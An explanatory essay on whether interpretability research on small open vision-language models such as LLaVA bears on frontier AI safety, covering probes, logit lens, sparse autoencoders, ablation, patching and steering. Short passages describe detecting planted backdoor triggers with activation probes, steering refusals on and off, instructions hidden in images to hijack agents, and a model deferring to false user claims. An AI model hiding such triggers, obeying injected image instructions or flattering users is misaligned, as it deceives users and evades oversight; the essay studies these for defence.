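# Whether vision-language interpretability research bears on frontier AI safety

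## The models, the methods and what "bearing on safety" could mean

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. Researchers who apply it to VLMs mostly work on small models whose weights anyone can download, such as the LLaVA family, which university and Microsoft researchers first released in 2023. Companies sell far larger systems that also accept images, and researchers disagree about whether work on the small models helps make the larger ones safe.

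*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) examines where a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model stores the identity of an object in a picture. The model turns each picture into 576 internal vectors, and the researchers found the object's identity mostly in the vectors that correspond to its region. When they overwrote about 33 vectors, those covering the object and a narrow border around it, the object disappeared from 72 per cent of the descriptions that had previously named it. Overwriting 40 random vectors had that effect in 2 per cent of cases. Frontier multimodal systems are the most capable current models that accept images. Whether this result helps anyone make them safe depends on what the experiment established and on what "help" means.

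### How LLaVA handles an image

LLaVA joins two existing networks. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used a single matrix to connect CLIP, an image network from OpenAI, to Vicuna, an open chat model. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the same group soon replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the image resolution, producing LLaVA-1.5, the version in the experiment above.

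Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a cat on a bed and asks what is on the bed. Software crops the photograph to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. The vision encoder, the network that turns an image into a list of vectors, then divides the square into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and produces one vector for each, 576 in total. This encoder is small, with about 0.3 billion parameters according to *Imp* (2024), a paper on compact multimodal models, and 24 layers according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), which modifies LLaVA's design. In every layer, the vector for one patch can draw on the vectors for all the others. The final vector for a patch of fur could therefore in principle hold information about the bed, the window or the whole room, so it was not obvious in advance that information about the cat would stay in the vectors for the patches that show it.

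The adapter, a small network, then converts the encoder's vectors into inputs the language model can process, giving each the same length as the vectors that represent words. The 576 resulting vectors are the visual tokens. They occupy positions in the input as words do, but they match no words in the vocabulary, and decoding them at this stage produces nothing meaningful.

The language model receives the visual tokens followed by the tokens of the question, and passes them all through 32 layers. Each layer updates every token's vector by adding the output of an attention step, which gathers information from other tokens, and the output of a feed-forward step, which works on each token alone. Attention only carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the question tokens can draw on the visual tokens but not the reverse. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at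 the final position by a matrix to get a score for every word in the vocabulary, and "cat" scores highest. Interpretability research studies the numbers the model computes along the way, which are called activations.

Training took only about 26 hours on eight A100 processors. The developers first froze both large networks and trained the adapter alone on 558,000 pairs of images and captions. They then trained the adapter and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. For the original LLaVA, Liu and colleagues had produced the instruction data with a text-only GPT-4, which worked from captions and object coordinates rather than images. The language model accounts for more than 95 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's parameters at the 7-billion size, and it did nearly all of its learning on text. That is a good reason to try text-only interpretability methods on it, but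 it also makes LLaVA a rather particular kind of VLM.

### What frontier systems do differently

The most obvious difference is access. The makers of most frontier systems keep the weights private, so outsiders, including most academics, can send in an image and read the reply but cannot record or change activations. Every method of mechanistic interpretability requires doing one or the other. The companies' own employees can still study these systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes interpretability work on the activations of GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither of which the public can download.

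Frontier systems also do different work from LLaVA, which answers a question about a picture in a single response. A frontier system of late 2026 may spend hours on a task, repeatedly taking a screenshot, reading it, clicking or typing something, and taking another screenshot to see what happened. Many of these images result from its own earlier actions, and some contain material that strangers wrote, such as web pages and email attachments. A mistake that would make LLaVA give a wrong caption can make such a system send a wrong payment or delete a file.

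LLaVA-1.5 could hardly do this work even with suitable training, because it shrinks images to 336 pixels. A common computer screen is 1,080 pixels high, so a letter 12 pixels tall would shrink to less than 4. Liu and colleagues built a variant that cuts larger images into tiles and encodes each one separately, but only for images up to 448 pixels. Makers of frontier systems seldom publish how images enter their models, so that part of the design may differ from LLaVA's as well. Neo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for significantly different architectures, and that naming an object is simpler than reasoning in several steps.

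### Methods that read activations

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes diagnostic tools, which read activations without changing the computation, from causal tools, which change something inside the model and measure the effect. The distinction matters because reading activations can establish that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it, since a network may carry information that no later step uses.

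A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect a property, such as harmful intent in a request. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activation vector by learned weights and turns the result into a prediction. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a separate linear probe for each layer of three open models, on 50,000 images, to predict the grid position that an image token came from. The probes could recover position in the early layers of the vision encoders, but the information had largely vanished by the last layers. In the language models, their success started low and rose quickly, peaking at layer 12 in LLaVA-7B, layer 13 in LLaVA-13B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B. The paper's explanation is that the adapter's output still strongly marks the four corners of the picture, which seems to be enough for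 the language model to work out roughly where each row of patches ends.

A successful probe for position is decent evidence that the middle layers contain that information, but no evidence that the model uses it when someone asks where the cat is. Barez and colleagues list several ways a successful probe can mislead. It may have learned something that merely correlates with the property, and a sufficiently flexible probe can find a pattern in noise. A standard check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If the probe scores 90 per cent on real labels and 85 on random ones, most of its accuracy reflects its own ability to fit labels rather than information in the model. Failure is ambiguous too, since a weak probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

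The logit lens needs no training. It takes the activation at an intermediate layer and applies the matrix that normally converts the final layer's activation into word scores. The words with the highest scores suggest what the activation represents. Neo and colleagues tried this on LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens with 170 photographs of large objects. At the best layer for each photograph, an average of 23.7 per cent of the positions covering the object decoded to the object's name. That layer was on average number 25.7 of 33 (a count that presumably includes the input to the first of the 32 layers). Sometimes the decoded words were more specific than the object's name, such as "diam" and "cross" on a patterned sweater.

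The researchers had not expected this to work, since LLaVA was never trained to predict the next piece of an image. Still, about three quarters of the positions on the object did not decode to its name, even at the best layer. Some of these may have decoded to a more specific word. Others may have failed because the lens assumes that an intermediate activation is already in the format the last step needs.

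One of their smaller observations shows the difference between information being present in a model and the model using it. In a photograph of apples, the lens turned up number words at positions in the background, as if the model had stored a count there. When the researchers overwrote the tokens at those positions, the model's description of the picture did not change, and the numbers still appeared in the lens. They suspect that the numbers were a by-product of the language model's own processing. An analyst with only the lens might well have reported them as LLaVA's counting mechanism.

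A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set. A feature is a direction in activation space that appears to stand for one concept. The motive for using SAEs is that single neurons usually respond to several unrelated concepts and so make poor units of explanation. In the basic version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

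where h is the original activation, z is the list of feature strengths, and D is the decoder that turns those strengths back into an activation. The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

A probe can find only the property its maker had in mind, whereas an SAE needs no labels and may find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Researchers then name each feature by inspecting the inputs that activate it most. The result is a workable decomposition of the activations, but others may be just as good. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features come back. They also describe a fault called absorption. A feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short"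 because a separate feature for "short" already represents that it starts with S. A detector that relied on the more general feature would therefore have unexplained misses, which is serious if it is meant to catch something dangerous.

### Methods that change activations

The simplest way to test whether a model uses some information is ablation, which means overwriting part of the model's activations and checking what it then gets wrong. In the opening experiment, Neo and colleagues replaced selected visual tokens with an average token computed from 50,000 images, so that the language model would still receive inputs of normal magnitude. Using 4,318 photographs of small objects, they asked the model to describe the image and to say whether the object was present. On a hand-picked set of 100 images, they asked a specific question such as "What is on the bed?" The table gives the percentage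 of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers that became wrong.

| Tokens overwritten (average number) | Description | Yes/no question | Specific question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object only (12.6) | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| Object and one-patch border (33.4) | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| Object and two-patch border (60) | 77 | 64 | 92 |
| Unusually large "register" tokens (3.1) | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Tokens ranked highest by a gradient method (40) | 49 | 36 | 50 |
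| Random tokens (40) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The border matters a lot, so some of the information leaks into neighbouring patches. The register tokens matter little. Earlier work had suggested that these few background tokens with very large values hold a summary of the whole image, but the language model apparently does not rely on them, at least for this task. The researchers kept only photographs in which the model failed to name the object once noise covered it. This was a sensible guard against lucky guesses from context, but it means the percentages describe only cases where the object's own pixels were needed. They exclude, for example, a kitchen scene in which the model would infer the oven anyway.

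They also blocked attention between chosen tokens. When they stopped the final position from attending to the object and its border in layers 15 to 24, performance fell to 82 per cent of its normal level. When they did so in every layer, it fell to 67 per cent. They take this to mean that the model extracts object information directly from the object's tokens in the middle to late layers. That seems right, but the model must also get information by other routes, perhaps through the words in the question, because it keeps two thirds of its performance with the direct route blocked.

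Activation patching is a more refined test. A researcher runs the model on a clean input and on a version altered in one respect, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a review of these methods, explains that copying from the clean run into the altered run tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying in the reverse direction tests whether it is necessary.

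Take the photograph of the cat again, and a second version in which an editor has replaced the cat with a dog. Let the answer score be the model's score for "cat" minus its score for "dog". Suppose that it is +4 on the clean image and −2 on the altered one. The researcher now runs the model on the altered image, but at one layer copies in the clean activations for the patches where the animal is, and the score comes out at +1. The recovered share of the effect is

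(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 50%.

The patch has closed half of the distance between the two runs. It has also changed the answer from "dog" to "cat", because +1 is above zero, so a recovery of 50 per cent can be enough to change the model's answer. This does not mean that half of the model's knowledge of the cat sits in that layer. Each layer builds on the one before, and the same patch at a neighbouring layer might also recover 50 per cent, or 80, so the shares for different layers need not add up to 100. The recovery also depends on which positions are patched. The researcher would learn nothing from copying the layer's full output at every position, because everything after that point depends on that output and the recovery would automatically be 100 per cent.

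Barez and colleagues warn that this measure becomes unstable when the clean and altered scores are close together, because the denominator approaches zero, and that it can come out above 1 or below 0, which is hard to interpret. Null results also need care. If removing some information leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have had a second copy or another route to the same answer. The experiment with the apple photograph therefore doesn't rule out that the model used the number words, even though it failed to show that it did.

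Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations. To build the vector, researchers commonly average the activations over examples of a behaviour they want and subtract the average over examples of one they do not want. They then add a multiple of the difference while the model runs. In text models, this can turn refusals of harmful requests on and off. A successful steer is evidence that the vector's direction influences the behaviour, but it does not explain how the model normally produces that behaviour, since the added vector may act on several features at once or cause computation that would not otherwise occur. A direction that works on one model or one kind of input may also fail on another.

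Some safety work does not need causal evidence. An alarm, for example, only has to go off at the right time. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on text models in which researchers had planted a hidden harmful behaviour that a certain trigger sets off. Other researchers built a simple detector from the models' activations on a few question-and-answer pairs, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99 per cent where chance is 50, although its builders had used no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. They suspected that the two kinds of input produced such different activations that many directions would have separated them, so a planted behaviour may be an easy target. The survey accepts probes for early detection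 and triage, but treats judging a model's safety or alignment from probe results as improper.

### Three senses of "bearing on safety"

In one sense, the LLaVA experiment bears on frontier safety if its finding holds in frontier systems. If such a system also keeps an object's identity in the tokens that cover the object, an engineer at the company that built it might check whether the system had registered a warning box on the screen before it clicked past the box. How closely the system must match LLaVA depends on the use. The engineer needs only the general pattern, because she can look up the right layer herself, but reusing a probe trained on LLaVA would require a far closer match. Neo and colleagues mention more modest practical aims, namely fewer hallucinations (descriptions of things that are not in the picture) and better factual accuracy.

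Somebody else may care only whether a method developed on images works on frontier systems, even if those systems store information about objects somewhere else entirely. Neo and colleagues used photographs in which people had already marked the objects, so they knew which tokens ought to matter and could compare their ablation results with that expectation. Nobody can mark the location of a deceptive intention in the same way. If a method finds objects whose locations are known, that is some reason to trust it where the answer is unknown, though how much reason is debatable.

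Vision-language interpretability might also cover a risk that text-only work misses. An attacker might place an instruction inside an image that a frontier system reads during a task. If a monitor trained on text activations detects the instruction anyway, specialised work on vision adds little in that case. If the monitor misses it, someone has to find out how images are processed differently inside the model. Locating where LLaVA represents an object, such as a cat, does not show whether the monitor would detect the instruction.

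People in this debate often answer different senses of the question. The dispute over whether small-model results carry over to frontier models is about findings. The case for visual tasks as testbeds is about methods, and it can hold even if none of the findings transfer. The objection that vision work is redundant mostly concerns risks, because it rests on the assumption that text-only research already covers the ones that matter. The objection that the work is premature has more to do with whether the methods are ready. An objection can therefore be strong against one claim and nearly irrelevant to another. Closed weights, for instance, prevent an outside researcher from checking whether a LLaVA finding holds in a frontier system, but the researcher can still discover on LLaVA that a popular method gives wrong answers.

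## The case that small open models inform us about frontier ones

Researchers who expect findings on LLaVA to help with frontier systems need the two to share general mechanisms, but not to be near copies. They can point to the recipe that most VLMs of known design share, and to evidence that large networks trained on similar data come to represent the world in similar ways. They can also argue that outsiders need open weights to change something inside a model and see how its answer changes.

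### A shared recipe

LLaVA's combination of an image encoder, an adapter and a text-trained language model has become a standard design. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied ten open VLMs with up to 72 billion parameters, all of which broadly follow this design. The models use parts from many developers. Their encoders include CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT, and their language models include versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen, InternLM and DeepSeek.

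*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) cites earlier work in which a single linear map from a vision model to a language model was enough for good captions and good answers about pictures. If such a simple connection is enough, the language model probably processes images mostly with mechanisms it learned from text. A frontier system presumably contains a large text-trained network too, so a mechanism in the language model of a small VLM has a fair chance of having a counterpart there. The argument is weaker for anything that depends on the encoder or the adapter, which makers of frontier systems seldom describe.

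### Whether large networks converge

Huh and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect similarity. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". A photograph and its caption, for example, are both partial records of the same event. They argue that fewer representations work for a network that has to do many tasks, that a larger network is more likely to find the best of them, and that training tends to favour simple solutions.

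They also prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world, in which each event produces one image and one caption and neither loses any information. In that world, a network learns to judge which observations tend to occur close together. If it learns this perfectly, the inner product of its vectors for two observations a and b equals

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

The logarithm measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. These probabilities depend only on the events, so a network trained on the images and one trained on the captions end up with the same inner products. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues accept that the proof does not strictly cover them.

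Their main experiment used 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model, and for its caption, the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The score for item i is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

s(i) = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k, with k = 10

Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest alignment score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with most of the differences still unexplained.

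*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later criticised how this convergence was measured. The researchers shuffled the pairs of images and captions to see how similar two models look when no real relationship exists. Wider networks scored higher even on shuffled pairs when compared using global measures, which compare the whole layout of two representations. Deeper networks also scored higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. After a correction for both effects, the apparent convergence on global measures largely disappeared, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained.

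In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) challenged the surviving part of the claim. When they enlarged the collection in which the models look for neighbours from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score of one vision-language pair fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so both models pick it. Among millions, the vision model can pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Agreement held steady when they kept the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the collection as it grew. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the detail within them differently.

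Two replies have followed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the collapse to the growth of the collection itself, since a fixed list of ten neighbours is a stricter test in a larger collection. This fits Koepke and colleagues' complaint that the original test was too coarse. They had also found that newer language models no longer align better with vision as they get stronger. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) used better captions and found that stronger models did align better. Across 21 language models, alignment with vision had a correlation of 0.66 with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, when the captions were detailed and written by people, and 0.26 when they were short and synthetic. Scores on a test of mathematical reasoning showed no significant correlation with alignment.

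The case requires a small VLM to resemble a large one, though, so agreement between an image model and a text model is mostly irrelevant. The same papers report more encouraging results for models of the same kind. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models with the same type of input maintained their agreement as the collection grew. Herbst and colleagues report scores of around 0.5 for such pairs, compared with a little over 0.3 at best for an image model paired with a text model. Some of this higher agreement may come from shared design, because two of their three vision models, DINOv2 and DINOv3, are successive versions of the same one. None of these comparisons could include a closed model, since they all require access to activations.

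The hypothesis also concerns representations rather than the computations that use them. Two models can both represent a cat as more similar to a dog than to a lorry and still produce an answer about the cat in different ways. Convergence would make it more likely that a frontier model has a direction for "blue" that researchers could find, but they would still need other evidence to learn how the model uses it.

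### Why outsiders need open weights

Someone who doubts the convergence argument may still want to study small models, because independent researchers have nowhere else to run causal experiments. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes the general point that the information available about a model determines the kinds of inference it can support. Company staff can run causal experiments on closed models, but outsiders have to take their word for the results.

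This argument shows where researchers can obtain evidence. It does not show that the evidence generalises to frontier models, so it relies on the other two arguments for that. Its strength depends on what the open-model experiments have found.

### From locating objects to explaining errors

Neo and colleagues traced an object's identity in LLaVA to the visual tokens that cover it, and found that these tokens come to resemble words for the object in the later layers. They also noticed a parallel with text-only models. When a text-only model completes a sentence about a fact, its early and middle layers add information about the subject to the tokens that name it, and later layers carry the relevant information to the final position. LLaVA seemed to handle the patches of an object much as a text model handles the words for a subject. One would expect this similarity if LLaVA's language model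 does most of the processing and reuses what it learned from text.

The parallel has limits. Blocking the final position's access to the rest of the image in the early layers cut performance to 88 per cent of normal, so the surroundings contribute something in those layers. Basu and colleagues had suggested that LLaVA summarises the image in its last visual tokens. Neo and colleagues saw no effect when they blocked information from flowing into the last row of tokens, although their task was easier than the one Basu and colleagues had used.

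With the logit lens, Neo and colleagues could decode the object's name at only about a quarter of the positions that covered it, and in the small Qwen2-VL-2B the figure was 6.5 per cent. Later work suggests that the lens underestimates how much the visual tokens contain. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that visual tokens in late layers often decode to commas, articles and prepositions. After the researchers removed a bias towards such text that the tokens shared, the same positions decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". *LatentLens* (2026) describes a different distortion. The last step of a language model predicts the next word, so the lens tends to return a plausible continuation instead of the content of the token. On a picture of written text, the lens gave "potato" at a position where the paper's own method gave "couch".

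A more important difference is that Neo and colleagues studied pictures that LLaVA described correctly, whereas *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) examines what the visual tokens contain when a model wrongly answers a question about an object's colour, material or shape. Its probe applies the logit lens at every layer but ignores the absolute scores. For a question about the colour of a red traffic light, for example, it checks only whether "red" ranks above the other colours on the tokens that cover the light. By this test, the right information was present in 84.4 per cent of the errors of LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0 per cent of those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

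An imperfect probe could inflate these figures by reporting evidence that isn't there. Veikherman and colleagues therefore also ran it on degraded versions of the same pictures, for instance with the object blurred, and derived a lower bound:

share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (miss rate on originals / miss rate on degraded pictures)

A reliable probe should find much less once the evidence is gone. If it misses 15.6 per cent of the time on the original pictures and, say, 69 per cent on the degraded ones, the bound is about 77 per cent. The reported bounds are 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 for Qwen. Both depend on degraded pictures being a fair stand-in for pictures whose evidence the model never encoded, an assumption nobody can check directly. Some independent support comes from an intervention in which the researchers increased the model's attention to the object. This corrected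 errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not.

### When the answer follows expectation instead of the image

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues studied one way a model can fail to use what it has encoded. They showed ten VLMs 493 pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and asked for the colour. A model that answers "yellow" might not have encoded the blue, or it might have encoded the blue but given the answer it learned to expect from text. The researchers call the second error an arbitration failure.

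Their evidence that the models register the colour is good. Linear probes recovered it from activations a tenth of the way through each network with a score above 0.86, where chance is 0.5, and by the middle they scored above 0.99. The probes were about equally confident whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". On average, the distance between a model's activations for the blue banana and its activations for a normal one was 0.8 to 1.2 times as large in failed cases as in successful ones.

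The evidence about what decides the outcome is weaker. The researchers used the logit lens at the final position to track when the score for "blue" overtakes the score for "yellow". This happened 36 to 71 per cent of the way through the layers, depending on the model. Across the seven smaller models, the success rate correlated strongly with the gap between the two scores at the last layer (0.85), but only weakly with the strength of the encoding (0.20). But the model uses the last-layer scores to choose its answer, so the first correlation is nearly automatic.

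They then used activation patching on nine of the models, running each on the blue banana and, at one layer, copying in the activations from a run on a yellow banana. When they did this at every position, between 60 and 84 per cent of the answers changed from the true colour to the usual one. This is less informative than it looks, because copying every position makes the model finish the yellow-banana run. No answers changed in the other direction, which the researchers treat as a sign that the effect runs one way, but yellow-banana activations could hardly have pushed the answer towards blue.

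Copying only the image tokens changed 51 to 84 per cent of the answers, while copying only the text tokens changed at most 2 per cent, and copying only the final position at most 1 per cent. At the layers tested, the colour information that determines the answer is therefore still in the image tokens, which fits what Neo and colleagues found. The experiment does not identify a component that makes the model answer "yellow" rather than "blue", because it replaces the colour information and does not intervene on how the model selects between the two answers.

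The researchers also tried to make the models follow the image more often. They first steered three of them at every position, using the average difference between wrongly coloured and normal objects. They then used an SAE to strengthen 50 features associated with the image's colour and weaken 50 associated with the expected one. On 293 test pictures, the best setting for each model improved accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. For InternVL2-8B, 14 answers became right and 3 became wrong. The gains came from layers near the start of the network, and steering InternVL2 at the layer where the image's answer usually takes the lead barely improved accuracy. The best results are probably slightly inflated because the researchers selected them after trying five layers per model. The tests also used wrongly coloured objects, and a steered model might start to misreport the colour of ordinary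 bananas.

The study provides convincing evidence that small VLMs often have the right colour available when they give the wrong one. It provides much less evidence about why they don't use it, and its interventions changed behaviour only slightly.

### When the answer follows a false prompt

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gets closer to a mechanism. The misleading information comes from the user's words rather than the model's expectations. The researchers took pictures whose objects a model could count correctly and asked it to describe one to five more objects than there were, as in "Describe the four waterlilies" for a picture of three. With two to four objects, the models mostly reported the true number but accepted the false one in roughly 20 to 40 per cent of cases. With more objects, they accepted it up to 80 or 90 per cent of the time.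 One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

The attention step in each layer consists of many units, called heads, that work in parallel. The researchers knocked out one head at a time, replacing its output with an average, and ranked the heads by how often this made a model switch from the false number to the true one. They then knocked out the top few together. The figures in the table are percentages of the answers to the misleading prompts.

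| Model (7 billion parameters) | Heads removed | False number, before → after | True number, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 10 | 43 → 1 | 46 → 78 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3 | 57 → 3 | 38 → 71 |
| Janus-Pro | 10 | 64 → 10 | 31 → 71 |

Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers lowered the share of false answers by only 2 to 6 percentage points. Ordinary counting did not get worse, and in LLaVA-OneVision it improved by about 4 points. Results on three other tests changed little.

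The same heads also affected answers about colour. When the researchers asked the models to describe an object in a colour it did not have, removing the heads they had found using counting tasks reduced false answers from 99 to 5 per cent in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80 to 20 in Qwen2-VL, and from 85 to 45 in Janus-Pro. This is far stronger causal evidence than the arbitration study offers, because removing a small, identified part of each model made the false answers much less common.

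Many of the heads are in the language model's first layer, before much of the processing that combines text with image. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use different image encoders but the same language model, Qwen2, and they share five of their ten most influential heads, including the top two. The tendency to repeat a false prompt therefore seems to come largely from the language model. This strengthens the case for applying the findings to frontier systems, because the language model is the part they are most likely to share. But the evidence comes from three models of the same modest size, and the researchers warn that the heads may not generalise to much larger ones.

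### Taking a finding to a closed model

Outside researchers cannot disable attention heads in frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra. But a finding about how a small open model works can imply a prediction about how a frontier model behaves, and anyone can test that prediction through the public interface.

If the arbitration account holds for a closed model, the model should still have information about an object's true colour when it names the usual one. Suppose a tester shows it 400 wrongly coloured objects, such as a blue banana, and it names the usual colour for 40 of them. The tester then shows those 40 pictures again and offers a choice between the true colour and a third one, such as "Is this banana blue or green?" The choice excludes yellow, the answer that the model's expectations favour. A model that had missed the colour entirely would have to guess, and would get about 20 right.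 The arbitration account predicts a number much closer to 40.

The test needs a control, because the model might have perceived the blue only faintly, enough to rule out green but not enough to outweigh a strong expectation. The tester should also show objects with no usual colour, such as umbrellas, in the same shades and lighting. If the model names those colours without trouble, faint perception becomes a less plausible explanation.

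Finding enough errors may be the hardest part. In the arbitration study, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL gave the true colour for 75 per cent of pictures, and the 72-billion version did so for 96 per cent. A frontier model may make so few mistakes on pictures of bananas that a tester would have to look for subtler conflicts, such as a familiar logo with one altered letter.

Nobody appears to have published this test for the arbitration finding, but others have built some of the tools. *DISSECT* (2026) tests 18 VLMs, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on scientific questions. In one procedure, the model describes the image without answering the question, then answers from its description without the image. If a model gets the answer right this way but wrong when it has the image, it must have been able to extract the information. The reverse result is harder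 to interpret, because the model's expectations can corrupt its description as well as its answer.

In the closest published case, which concerns a different failure, the prediction from open models did not hold for frontier models. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) examines spatial questions that a model can answer correctly when it responds directly but get wrong after a short chain of written reasoning. Six frontier models were also tested through their public interfaces, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. On one set of questions, five of the six scored at least 99.1 per cent, which left almost no errors to study. On a harder set, direct accuracy ranged from 60.1 to 96.7 per cent, but written reasoning did not significantly reduce any model's ability to tell the right answer from the wrong one, and it slightly improved GPT-6 Astra's.

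Some models still showed a trace of the failure. Gemini 4 Argon's written reasoning asserted a false spatial relation on 0.5 per cent of the hard questions it had answered correctly without reasoning, compared with 19.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Reasoning also corrected some wrong answers, which offset these losses, so a tester who looked only at total accuracy would have missed them. Closed models are also hard to compare cleanly. At its lowest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 still produced reasoning in 22.8 per cent of the calls on one set of pictures, so some of its "direct" answers involved reasoning.

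*OODBench* (2026) looks more favourable to the case. It reports that GPT-4o and Gemini get worse on unfamiliar images in much the same way as open models do, and an equivalence test supports this on all five measures. However, the test counts a closed model as equivalent if it stays within the normal variation among open models, so it is easier to pass when the open models differ more from one another. The prediction that closed models would behave like open ones was also not based on anything inside a model.

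### What a confirmed prediction leaves unproved

If the closed model does choose "blue" for nearly all of the 40 bananas, how much this supports the arbitration account depends on how likely the result would be under rival accounts. A researcher who starts out 50 per cent confident in the arbitration account, and thinks the result 90 per cent likely under it and 60 per cent likely under its rivals, should become only 60 per cent confident. If the result were just 10 per cent likely under the rivals, she should become 90 per cent confident. A successful prediction that the model will sometimes err like LLaVA would therefore give the account little support, because many mechanisms would produce such errors.

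The open models show how easily behaviour can mislead. Veikherman and colleagues point out that the final answer doesn't show whether evidence was missing or unused. Koepke and colleagues cite work in which models behave alike but have different internal representations. In the study of false prompts, all three models repeated false numbers, and removing a few heads reduced this in all three, but the heads worked differently. After the removal, when the prompt gave the correct number as a digit, Janus-Pro became less likely to repeat the digit and more likely to write the number as a word, while Qwen2-VL changed in the opposite direction. A tester who saw only the original answers would have had little reason to suspect this difference.

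An error in a frontier model has more possible explanations than the same error in a small one. If a frontier model goes along with "Describe the nine cats" when the image shows only seven, it may be copying the number through heads in its first layer, as the small models seem to. It may instead have detected seven cats but learned not to contradict the user. Removing the copying heads would fix the first problem but probably do nothing for the second, where more training on polite correction would be more likely to help.

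A successful prediction can thus justify a behavioural safeguard, such as a rule that an agent must count the items on a screen before it reads the user's claim about them, but not transferring a probe or a steering vector, or deciding which heads to remove. Those steps require someone with access to the weights to repeat the internal experiment, and the open-model work can save the company time in doing so. The search for copying heads needs only a set of pictures with known counts and one run of the test per head, and the results on small models suggest starting with the first layer of the language model.

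## The case that the findings do not carry over

Sceptics doubt that results on LLaVA would save a company much time, because frontier systems probably differ from it in design and training. Each difference threatens some findings more than others. For example, a model that learns about images differently might hold information in other tokens, while a different kind of attention mostly affects claims about individual heads. Outsiders often cannot tell which differences apply to a given closed system.

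### Images from the start

LLaVA is a late-fusion model, which means that its developers connected an image encoder to a language model already trained on text. In early fusion, one network learns from text and images together from the start, or nearly so. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) estimates how this choice affects prediction errors. At any given size, late fusion does better on images and worse on text. As models grow, the disadvantage on text stays about the same, but the advantage on images shrinks with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger would keep only a tenth of it. The paper concludes that early fusion becomes the better choice at scale. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that higher image resolution and training data with more documents that mix text and pictures also favour early fusion. Developers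 of large systems thus have a reason to abandon LLaVA's design, though these papers do not show which of them have.

In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) found that models trained from scratch on both images and text can process images internally in quite different ways from models built on a pretrained language model. They compared Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained from scratch, with four models built on language models, including LLaVA-OneVision and Pixtral. They looked for tokens that receive a lot of attention from the text and also carry information about the image. To measure that information, they used 10,000 animal photographs. For each photograph, they found the 30 others for which a token's vector was most similar and checked how many showed the same kind of animal.

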